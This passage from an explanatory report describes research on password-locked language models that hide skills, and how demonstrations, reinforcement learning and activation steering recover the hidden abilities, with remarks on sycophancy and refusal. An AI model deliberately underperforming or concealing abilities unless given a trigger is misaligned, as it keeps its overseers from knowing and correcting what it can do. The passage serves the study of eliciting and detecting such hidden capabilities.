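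A few good demonstrations were usually enough. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration often restored most of the lost performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Poor demonstrations restored only part of the lost performance, however many the researchers used.

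Reinforcement learning with a correctness check, but no demonstrations, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model still produced some correct answers. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one that solved almost nothing. A model locked into producing random tokens did not recover at all. Clay and colleagues found the same with their suppressed film quotation. A self-correction pipeline therefore cannot recover an ability that never appears in the model's outputs, whether that ability is hidden or missing, but a demonstration can easily restore a hidden one.

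Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide skills rather than conduct, so it is uncertain how far their results extend to conduct. Four example programs can't teach a model to program, so if a model can program after training on four, it must already have had the ability. But four example refusals might teach a model to refuse even if it had never had that tendency. When a model quickly learns conduct from demonstrations, we therefore can't tell whether the behaviour was hidden or new. This may not matter to a developer who only wants the behaviour, since a few examples would be enough either way.

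These models were also fairly easy to unlock. In a small artificial task, models that learned the password from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those that learned it in later fine-tuning. A behaviour that a model hides for more complicated reasons could be harder to restore.

Activation steering may produce a behaviour when prompts fail, because it changes a model's internal activity directly. In the sycophancy runs it improved on what the model produced by itself, but the researchers had to know which direction to steer, and the model already gave some honest answers. A direct test would take conduct that a model never shows under a wide range of prompts and compare steering, self-correction and a handful of demonstrations from the same starting point. None of the studies described here did this for honesty or refusal, so the case for using demonstrations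 to teach conduct rests mainly on results from programming and mathematics.
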